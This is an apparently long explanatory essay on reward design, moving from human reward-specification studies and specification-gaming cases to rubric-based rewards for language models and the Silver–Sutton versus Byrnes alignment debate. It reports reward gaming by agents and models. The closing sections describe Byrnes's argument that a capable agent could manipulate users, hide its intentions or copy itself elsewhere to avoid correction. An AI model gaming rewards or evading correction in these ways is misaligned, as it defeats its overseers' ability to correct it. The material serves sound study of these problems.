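In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog made a single move on a small grid, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with 0 for doing nothing. The 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid, so the researchers could add up the rewards and punishments a dog would receive on any route.

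One route goes three steps along the path, two steps back through the garden, and one step out to the starting tile. The responses of 36 participants gave this loop a positive total reward, averaging 1.20 per lap. A dog that cared enough about future treats could earn more by walking laps than by going into the house. Participants gave these rewards even though most of them thought dogs consider the future. When asked, 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, which is roughly what a lap offers.

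Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded nearly any move that kept the dog on the path, even moves away from the house, so the dog could earn treats by walking back and forth. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a learner trying to maximise its rewards.

Most people still made the mistake when they trained one dog for longer. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight days. The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, and on the last day it walked the loop. It still received a net positive reward from 24 of the 37 participants, with an average of 0.67. Participants gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, but most did not reduce them enough.

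A scripted dog can't respond to its rewards, so these participants never saw a dog exploit them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people trained programs that did learn from the feedback. Across all its experiments, people were still strongly biased towards using rewards as signals. A learner that interprets a treat as "that was right" can learn the task from such signals even if they allow a loop that yields net reward. It also behaves the same as a learner that maximizes reward when there is only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, so a teacher can use rewards as signals for a long time without trouble.

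### Experts with four numbers to choose

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a task that has a simple, correct reward. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

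A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards, such as one for not being thirsty. The best policy did the task properly under 25 of the 30 submitted rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants (83%) described choosing rewards by ranking the four situations from best to worst. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The ranking is reasonable, but an agent that stays by the water is hungry without being thirsty, so it can collect 0.3 at every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. A successful trip earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 during some ten steps of eating,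 and −9 on the way back, when the agent is both hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if we ignore the trips on which the agent gets thirsty before reaching the food. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay by the water and keep drinking.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a situation. Knowing this didn't always prevent mistakes. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that situation.

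The participants were mostly students, including 17 doctoral students and seven undergraduates, and all worked on the same artificial task. More experienced designers with more time might do better. But real tasks rarely have only four numbers to choose or a known right answer to check them against.

In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and changes the reward if the result looks wrong. But a bad result may come from a wrong reward or from an algorithm that learns poorly with a right one.

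Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards. When they changed the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the rewards by success changed almost completely. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A designer who keeps whichever reward works best may therefore have found one that suits a particular algorithm and its settings.

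This happened to the participants too. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

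### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research contains similar mistakes. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a review of 19 papers on training self-driving cars. Knox and four co-authors compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test this way gave the crash a higher return.

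It is easy to write the wrong reward because the mistake can be hidden until we add up the rewards for a whole trip. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 for a crash. Both numbers have the right sign, but driving four stretches and then crashing returns 4 − 1 = 3, while staying parked returns 0, so the car scores higher by crashing than by staying parked.

A car trained on such a reward wouldn't necessarily aim to crash, since driving safely all the way may earn an even higher return. Ranking outcomes in the wrong order matters when the car can't find a policy that does this, or when it has to weigh speed against risk.

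A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor trips that are too risky. Knox gives an example with 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. The same is true of any trip with a crash risk below one in six. A much larger penalty may not help, because some learning algorithms cut off large rewards. If an algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a crash at −1 million counts the same as one at −1.

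Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for instance by giving the car reward for staying near the centre of its lane. Knox and co-authors examined eight of these in detail. None separated these hints about how to drive from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using them.

Knox recommends keeping hints in a separate function from the reward for outcomes, so the designer can plot both totals during training. If the total with hints rises while the true total falls, the agent is learning to collect hints. The gardener could also test her reward the way Knox tested the driving rewards, by checking that the better of two whole afternoons has the higher return.

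### Means treated as ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that give credit for a step towards a goal as if it were worth having for its own sake. They distinguish a situation's reward, which is what it is worth right now, from its value, which also counts what it is likely to lead to. Holding a rake brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value when the lawn is covered in leaves.

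The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an "instrumental goal" with a reward of −1, and a "terminal goal" with a large reward M. From the common state, the agent can try to reach the instrumental goal, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, it can either stay or move on to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

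Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible average.

Suppose the designer sets the reward for the instrumental goal to M/20, which is 1, and gets the other two rewards right. Moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the true reward, it gets −1 at every step, which is the worst any policy could do.

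With these numbers, any written reward above about 0.2 at the instrumental goal has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that if a proxy reward mixes the true reward with any share of value, however small, the agent ends up with the worst policy when M is large enough and ε is small enough. In this example, a mixture of 93% reward and 7% value is enough to produce the worst policy.

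The basket task can have the same structure. Suppose leaves cover the lawn on about one day in a hundred. The robot can then take out the rake, which is worth −1 to the gardener because a robot with a rake gets in her way. The next day, it can clear the lawn into the basket, which is worth 20, after which she locks up the rake until more leaves fall. She notices that the robot never clears the lawn without the rake, so she sets the reward at 1 for each day the robot holds it. A robot that clears the lawn now averages a reward of 0.21 a day, while one that holds the rake and never clears the leaves averages 1.

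If leaves fell every day, the same reward would do no harm. The robot would earn 21 every three days, an average of 7 a day, by clearing the lawn. The trap arises only when the agent can't collect a large reward often but can repeat or prolong a step towards it at will. Potential-based shaping would also avoid the trap, because its bonuses cancel out.

The agent that sat by the water had this kind of problem, since drinking was useful only because it allowed the agent to eat. People can easily make this mistake when they rank situations by how good they are, because they naturally count what a situation will lead to.

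Programs that infer rewards from people's choices can also get the reward wrong. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables or be thinking of her health. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method that assumes people compare only the rewards they have already seen. If people also consider what comes next, and the method learns from enough comparisons of single steps, it recovers the value of each state and treats that value as the reward.

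They connect this with an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. But their proof covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem for later work.

A teacher could avoid the loops by giving 0 for the best action and, for any other action, a penalty equal to the value it loses. Every loop then earns 0 or less, so the agent gains nothing by walking in circles. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others, which notes that this reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But when a program had learned the penalties only approximately, agents trained on them did poorly in a set of test tasks. Part of the dog trainers' mistake was giving positive rewards for correct steps, which most people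 would consider the kinder way to teach.

### The Lego brick and the boat

In 2017, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks, so the team added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for lifting it.

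An early version of a brick-stacking task calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The agent turned the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without picking the brick up and stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better description of the desired result would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

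Another version rewarded the agent for holding the brick, and the agent did not stack it, because letting go would have ended the holding reward before the stacking reward began. This is the rake problem in a real experiment, and the designers found it only by watching the agent.

Popov and colleagues eventually found rewards that worked, and their trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found a way to avoid the smaller rewards. They started some practice runs partway through the task, using positions from the successful runs of an agent they had already trained. The simple reward for a finished stack was then enough, because the starting positions helped the agent learn, as the smaller rewards had, without changing what it was rewarded for.

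OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's existing score as the reward instead of writing their own because they assumed it would reflect progress in the race.

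An agent rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average. The score had presumably worked well enough for people because they wanted to win the race anyway. A reward based on finishing time would have matched the aim of winning, although the agent might have learned more slowly from it.

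### Games that people invent

Despite these failures, *Goals as reward-producing programs* suggests that ordinary people can put at least one kind of goal into rewards. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) placed people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. Participants described their games in ordinary language and could play and revise them. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games.

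They then translated each game by hand into a short program that computes the score from what a player does. Every program needed a description of the play and a scoring rule, and some also needed instructions for setting up the room or a condition for ending the game. In one game, the player puts a golf ball by the door, stands next to it and throws balls into a bin for 10 points each.

Even a simple throw requires a sequence of events in which the player holds the ball, the ball then moves without anyone holding it, and it ends up in the bin. To track such sequences, Davidson and colleagues based the interpreter for these programs on reward machines. They found 126 different building blocks of this sort. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once, so a fixed list of typical goals would have missed much of what people wanted.

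The researchers also built a program to invent games. It made 1,024 damaged copies of each real game by replacing part of the game's code at random, and learned to tell the real games from the copies. It then repeatedly altered and recombined candidate games, and kept the best of each type. One hundred people rated a selection of the results on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. Generated games with the same broad features as a participant's game got ratings that did not differ significantly from those of real games. Raters found generated games of new types less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. In one of these, the player aims golf balls at a bin and loses four points for each ball that stops in it.

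Games are an easy case for reward design because repeating a scoring action is usually the point. In a study by Davidson and colleagues, one participant gave a point for each throw that hit the wall and came back to the player's hands. Someone who does this a hundred times is playing well, but a gardener has no use for a robot that puts the same leaf in the basket a hundred times. The task was also easier because researchers who knew the scoring language translated the games into it, and they left out games that required too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school.

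### Treating the written reward as evidence

People often write the wrong reward, so *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that an agent treat what they write as a clue to the goal they intended. In the paper's main example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross several kinds of terrain, but she never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector's output is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. To avoid this, the robot works out which goals could have led Alice to write this reward, given the terrain she had in mind.

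Suppose the gardener tests her robot on a lawn without flowers and gives it a reward of 1 per leaf. The robot then moves to a garden with a flower bed in the way, where it can gather ten leaves by driving through the bed or eight by going around. Suppose also that she either doesn't mind damage to the flowers or values it at −6. The robot's program starts by giving each of these possible goals a probability of 50%.

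She could have written a reward for leaves alone or one that also had a penalty for flowers. On a lawn without flowers, both lead to exactly the same behaviour. Whatever her goal is, she is therefore equally likely to write either one, so we can put the probability of leaves alone at ½ in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she minds, given what she wrote, is

(½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

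Her reward gives the program no information about flowers. Driving through the bed is worth 10 − ½ × 6 = 7 on average and going around is worth 8, so the robot goes around.

Suppose instead that the test lawn had flowers in the way. If she minded damage to the flowers, she would probably have seen it and added a penalty, so the chance that she would have kept a reward based only on leaves is, say, 5%. If she didn't mind, that chance is, say, 95%. The probability that she minds is now 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%.

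| Test lawn | Probability that she minds | Worth of driving through | Worth of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flowers | 50% | 7 | 8 |
| Flowers in the way | 5% | 9.7 | 8 |

The same written reward leads to different behaviour because the fact that she left out flowers is evidence of what she wants only if she had a reason to mention them. A robot that took the reward literally would drive through the flower bed in both cases.

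This depends on the program knowing what the test lawn was like and including the intended goal among the possibilities it considers. If its list of goals mentions only leaves, it can't infer that the flowers matter. The calculation is also hard in a large problem, because the program needs to know how the robot would have behaved on the test lawn under each reward the gardener might have written.

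The program's starting probabilities also matter. A real garden contains things the test lawn lacked, such as a hose, a gravel path or a sleeping cat. If the program gives each of them a 50% chance of being precious, the robot may find no route worth taking. If it assumes that new things are usually harmless, the robot may run over the cat. Asking the gardener would help, but the robot would then be relying on her answer rather than on the reward she wrote.

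The program also needs a correct account of how people write rewards. The usual assumption is that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since 11 more participants wrote a reward that worked in the easy layout than in the hard one. But the best policy under one participant's reward was to drink water for ever. A program based on the usual assumption would treat the four numbers in that reward as evidence that the participant wanted an agent that drinks. A program that accounted for people's habit of ranking situations could interpret the same numbers as a ranking, with having eaten and drunk at the top.

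## How do today's AI systems turn many requirements into one reward?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, get rewards mainly from three sources: a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, automatic checks such as software tests, and a model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. An answer usually has to meet several requirements at once, so developers combine the results into one number, and how they combine them affects what the model learns.

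In this kind of training, the language model is the agent and the text so far is the state. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the reward usually arrives after the last one. By then the state includes the whole answer, so the reward can depend on any part of it and still be Markov. The two-basket problem therefore doesn't arise within an answer. Training needs a single number because each update makes an answer more or less likely, and the number sets the direction and size of the change.

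### Three sources of reward

To build a preference model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a network to give each answer A a score r(A), usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A is chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula predicts that 73% of choices will favour A, rising to 88% if A's score is higher by 2. The score then becomes the reward.

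The formula assumes that each answer has a single score shared by all raters, and that how often people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If people choose A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, the formula implies that they choose A over C nine times out of ten. It cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. The gap between two scores also depends on how consistently people choose one answer over the other, so if every rater finds A very slightly better than B, A's score ends up far above B's. Training maximises the average score, which treats an even chance of scoring 0 or 2 as equal to a certain 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles, but nobody asked the raters about gambles.

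Automatic checks can provide rewards without raters. An answer to a mathematics problem can earn 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs using three rewards of this kind: the share of tests the program passed, 1 if it ran without errors, and 1 if it passed every test and the response stayed within a length limit.

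Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each question, which is a list of 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. Another model, the judge, gives a verdict c of 1 for each criterion that the answer meets and 0 for each that it doesn't. With a weight w for each of k criteria, the reward is

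(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. An automatic check is the special case with one criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations. It scored 35.9% after training on these ratings, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric, and 23.9% when the judge had neither. Single ratings also did better overall than the weighted sum. But with single ratings, a developer can't look up how much added clarity would make up for a factual error in the judge's view.

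Developers often mix these sources. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 combined automatic checks, learned reward models and a separately weighted reward based on length.

### Breaking a tie between safety and style

Suppose the gardener asks a chatbot how to get moss off her patio. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria: the method works, the steps are in order, and the answer is brief, safe and well written. One answer recommends mixing two cleaners that give off a toxic gas, so it fails the safety criterion but meets the other four. Another is clumsily written but meets every other criterion. Both score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so training treats them as equally good.

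A gate breaks the tie by setting the reward to 0 whenever an answer is unsafe, so the dangerous answer gets 0 and the clumsy one still gets 0.8. A larger weight on safety also breaks the tie. If safety has a weight of 3 and the other criteria have 1 each, the dangerous answer scores 0.57 and the clumsy one 0.86. At that weight, the dangerous answer still ties with a safe one that fails three other criteria. With a weight above 4, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.

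Even so, the gate doesn't give safety absolute priority, because training maximises the average reward. A model that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten and a perfect one otherwise has a higher average (0.9) than a model that is always safe but clumsy (0.8). As with the robot that might injure a child, a harsher penalty would reduce the risk worth taking but not eliminate it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate that sets the reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A program checks each criterion where possible, and a judge handles the rest. They used this reward to train a model that reads images and text, and compared it with one trained only on checks of the final answer. The first model had a higher average over 15 tests with each of three sets of training questions: 77.7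 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The two methods differ in several ways, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, ran a cleaner comparison, changing only how verdicts were combined. They studied criteria that depend on each other. For example, an answer shouldn't get credit for supporting a claim with evidence if the claim is false. A weighted sum gives the credit anyway, while a hard gate removes it completely.

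Their method, a soft gate, multiplies the score for the later criterion by q + (1 − q)λ, where q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the earlier criterion, and λ is 0.2 for a strong dependence and 0.6 for a weak one. Suppose the judge gives the evidence a score of 0.9 but estimates only a 40% chance that the claim is true. With λ at 0.2, the evidence score drops to 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.47.

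The researchers trained two small open models with each method and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. A separate, larger model graded the results. The table gives averages over the three sets of tasks.

| Way of combining | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
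| Soft gate | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Lv and colleagues suggest that the hard gate did worst because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict can wipe out credit that an answer deserves. When people compared answers from the soft-gate and weighted-sum models, they preferred the soft-gate answer in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

A hard gate, which gives a reward only if a condition is met, can work better when a program checks the condition. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The model quickly learned to keep its responses short, but they became less accurate. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often it exceeded the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students,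 rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, break ties by treating criteria like exam questions. Their program estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then finds the overall quality that best fits the verdicts on an answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria after training with this reward than after training with a weighted sum. Each result comes from a single training run.

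This method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. That may be reasonable for a science explanation, but it is doubtful for safety and style. If good writing were a better guide to overall quality than safety is, the method could favour the answer with the toxic gas. Yazdani and colleagues distinguish how much a criterion should count from how well it indicates quality.

Equal weights may not produce a tie. Many judges give a continuous score based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured the gap between the average scores of answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Suppose the gap is 10 for safety and 30 for style, and there are five equally weighted criteria.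 Failing on safety then lowers an answer's total score by 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points on average and failing on style lowers it by 6, so the dangerous answer usually beats the clumsy one.

Fan and colleagues tried using the correct verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. The share of groups of answers that the reward put entirely in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because rescaling divides by the gap, which magnifies errors on criteria that the judge can hardly detect. They got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers. However, they define the right order by the number of criteria met, so by their standard the dangerous and clumsy answers are equally good.

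### Adding before or after normalising

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

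Liu and colleagues point out that this normalisation loses information if developers add several rewards together first. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, the normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so meeting both requirements earns no more credit than meeting one. If the program normalises each reward separately and then adds them, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. A final rescaling over all the questions in a batch keeps the numbers from growing as developers add more rewards.

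They tested this on several small models. With separate normalisation, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use software tools with an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% when they added the rewards first, and it used the required format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% instead of 23.1% and exceeded the length limit less often. The 7B version did better on three of five mathematics tests and slightly worse on the other two. Training it with both separate normalisation and the gate on length raised its AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 57.7% and cut the share of responses over the limit from 85.6% to 12.3%.

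*Two is better than one* (2026) also found that adding the rewards first lowers accuracy. One of its two rewards had a much larger scale than the other and dominated the updates.

Separate normalisation doesn't settle the patio case. With only the dangerous answer and the clumsy one in the group, the values for safety are −0.71 and 0.71, the values for style are the reverse, and both answers total 0. In a larger group, the relative weight of safety and style depends on what other answers the model happens to write. If the group also contains a perfect answer and a second one that is safe but clumsy, safety failures are rarer than style failures and so count for more. The dangerous answer then gets −0.63 and the original clumsy one −0.37. If the fourth answer is dangerous and well written instead, these two values swap and the dangerous answer comes out ahead.

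Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, go further and divide each reward among the parts of the answer it concerns. The model processes its own answer twice, with and without the information that the automatic check uses. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of the credit or blame, so a reward for correct formatting can affect mainly the formatting. The researchers report that in tests on database queries, tool use and instructions with several constraints, their method learned faster and produced better results than the methods they compared it with.

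### Limits on rates

A developer may want at most 5% of answers to be harmful and at most 10% to be refusals. These limits apply to averages, like the gardener's limit on damage to the flower bed, so no fixed penalty is sure to produce the right behaviour. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each limit its own adjustable penalty, like the one that rose and fell with the damage.

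Normalisation can cancel this penalty. Suppose two answers differ only in harm, and their rewards are 0 and −1. If the penalty rises until the rewards are 0 and −5, the normalised values are still 0.71 and −0.71. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found this problem in training a model that answers questions about images. The penalty kept climbing without changing the model's behaviour, and the harm rate was 10.2% with the limit and 8.9% without it. Normalising the harm scores separately, before multiplying them by the penalty, would preserve the penalty's influence relative to the other rewards. Liu and colleagues apply their weights this way.

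The program also needs an accurate estimate of the harm rate. A scorer can rank answers correctly and still report an average harm rate of 3% when the true rate is 8%, so a limit of 5% has no effect. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable penalty with a fixed one that applies only when the estimated average harm exceeds the limit. This avoids the problem of a changing penalty, but somebody has to choose how large the fixed penalty is.

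### When raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer about the moss and 40% prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry formula scores the brief answer about 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if every rater were unsure and chose the brief answer 60% of the time. In both cases, a model that maximises the score gives everyone the brief answer. In the first case, this means the same 40% of people are disappointed every time.

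The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. If the 60% who prefer the brief answer gain 1 each from it, while the other 40% are beginners who can't follow it and lose 5 each, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. Adding up utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would favour the detailed answer, but the preference model favours the brief one because more people chose it.

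Disagreement can also produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters compare the gardener's three afternoons, one judging only by leaves, one only by flowers and one only by quiet, their majority votes form the same cycle as her preferences did. The best fit then gives all three afternoons the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is always two to one.

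Some disagreements go away if the score can depend on the user as well as the answer. If the conversation shows that the user is a beginner, the preference model can score the detailed answer higher. This is the same remedy as adding memory to the robot's state. It doesn't help when people disagree about what a chatbot should do for everyone, such as which questions it should refuse.

AI judges raise the same problem. To train their judge, Yu and colleagues had several leading models grade each answer and kept the median verdict. If two models pass an answer on a criterion and a third fails it, the judge is trained on the same verdict as if all three had agreed. This reduces random errors but also hides real ambiguity in the criterion.

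### Requirements that stay in words

Training uses the single number only to update the model. The requirements stay in sentences that people can read and revise, and separate verdicts show which criteria an answer failed. The wording of the criteria also affects the results. In the table above, Lv and colleagues got more than half of the soft gate's improvement by writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that a list of criteria written for each question worked better than one generic list for every question.

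This flexibility is useful because models can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric while giving worse answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubrics gained 5.5 points for coverage but lost 28.1 on criteria written by physicians, as scored by a judge not used in training.

Formally, a rubric, a judge and a fixed rule for combining verdicts make up an ordinary reward function, which takes a question and an answer and returns one number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a weighted sum as the basic form. A gate also gives one number, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* overstates its claim that one number can represent several aims only as a weighted sum. Being able to compute a number for every answer is weak evidence for the reward hypothesis, which requires the numbers to rank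 policies in the order that the intended goal implies. Adjustable penalties and separate normalisation don't use a fixed reward function, because the number that an answer receives depends on the model's current behaviour.

The practice also bears on the dispute between Sutton and Vamplew's group. Training needs one number for each answer or token, but developers find it easier to specify and correct a list of requirements, which was Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument for keeping rewards separate.

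### Learning which signals to reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to depend less on people's judgments of their answers. An expert who judges a cake recipe without baking it can reward only what looks good, so the agent can't discover better recipes that experts underrate. They propose basing rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels, or a person's report of how the cake tasted.

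No single measurement would suit every request, so they suggest using a neural network to select and combine measurements. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent would maximise this number, and the user's feedback would adjust the network. If the user reported being exhausted, for example, the network could give less weight to steps and more to sleep.

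This would make rewards easier to specify, because users would only have to react to results. Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, because people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, where the agent pursues exactly what people want.

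In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a powerful agent could get a high reward from any such combination of signals in ways nobody wants. For example, it could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. Including the user's feedback in the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes compares a network that chooses among a hundred signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit". A better way of choosing among combinations doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

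Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward. Developers today can switch off an agent that misbehaves, change its reward and train it again. An agent that plans well enough would anticipate this and could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes applies this argument to future agents that learn mostly from reward, and is less worried about language models that get most of their behaviour from human writing.

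Silver had argued in a podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its paperclips caused distress. He did not claim to have the answers and said that much more research was needed. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to stop agents from gaming their rewards anyway, in order to build extremely capable ones. Byrnes replied that ordinary corrections would probably fix dishonesty in the language models of the time without new ideas, but that future agents would rely much more on reinforcement learning.

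Silver and Sutton's proposal makes it easier for people to specify a reward, but they don't describe a combination of signals that would be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. Byrnes's examples don't prove that every combination is dangerous. But user feedback can select a good reward only if the network can represent one, and the proposal doesn't show that it can, or that the agent would pursue the intended goal.

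## Does a simple reward still work when the agent becomes more capable?

A simple reward can work for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one, because the stronger agent can keep raising the rewarded quantity even when doing so causes more harm than good. Tests of language models don't show this pattern consistently, since some of the most capable models often cheat on their tasks while others hardly ever do. Researchers also disagree about whether training an agent on a reward makes it pursue that reward at all.

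### When leaves crowd out flowers

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. The robot's reward includes some of these features but not all.

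Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If the flowers were still above their minimum, the robot could reduce them slightly, spend the freed resources on leaves and get a higher reward, so it would not have settled.

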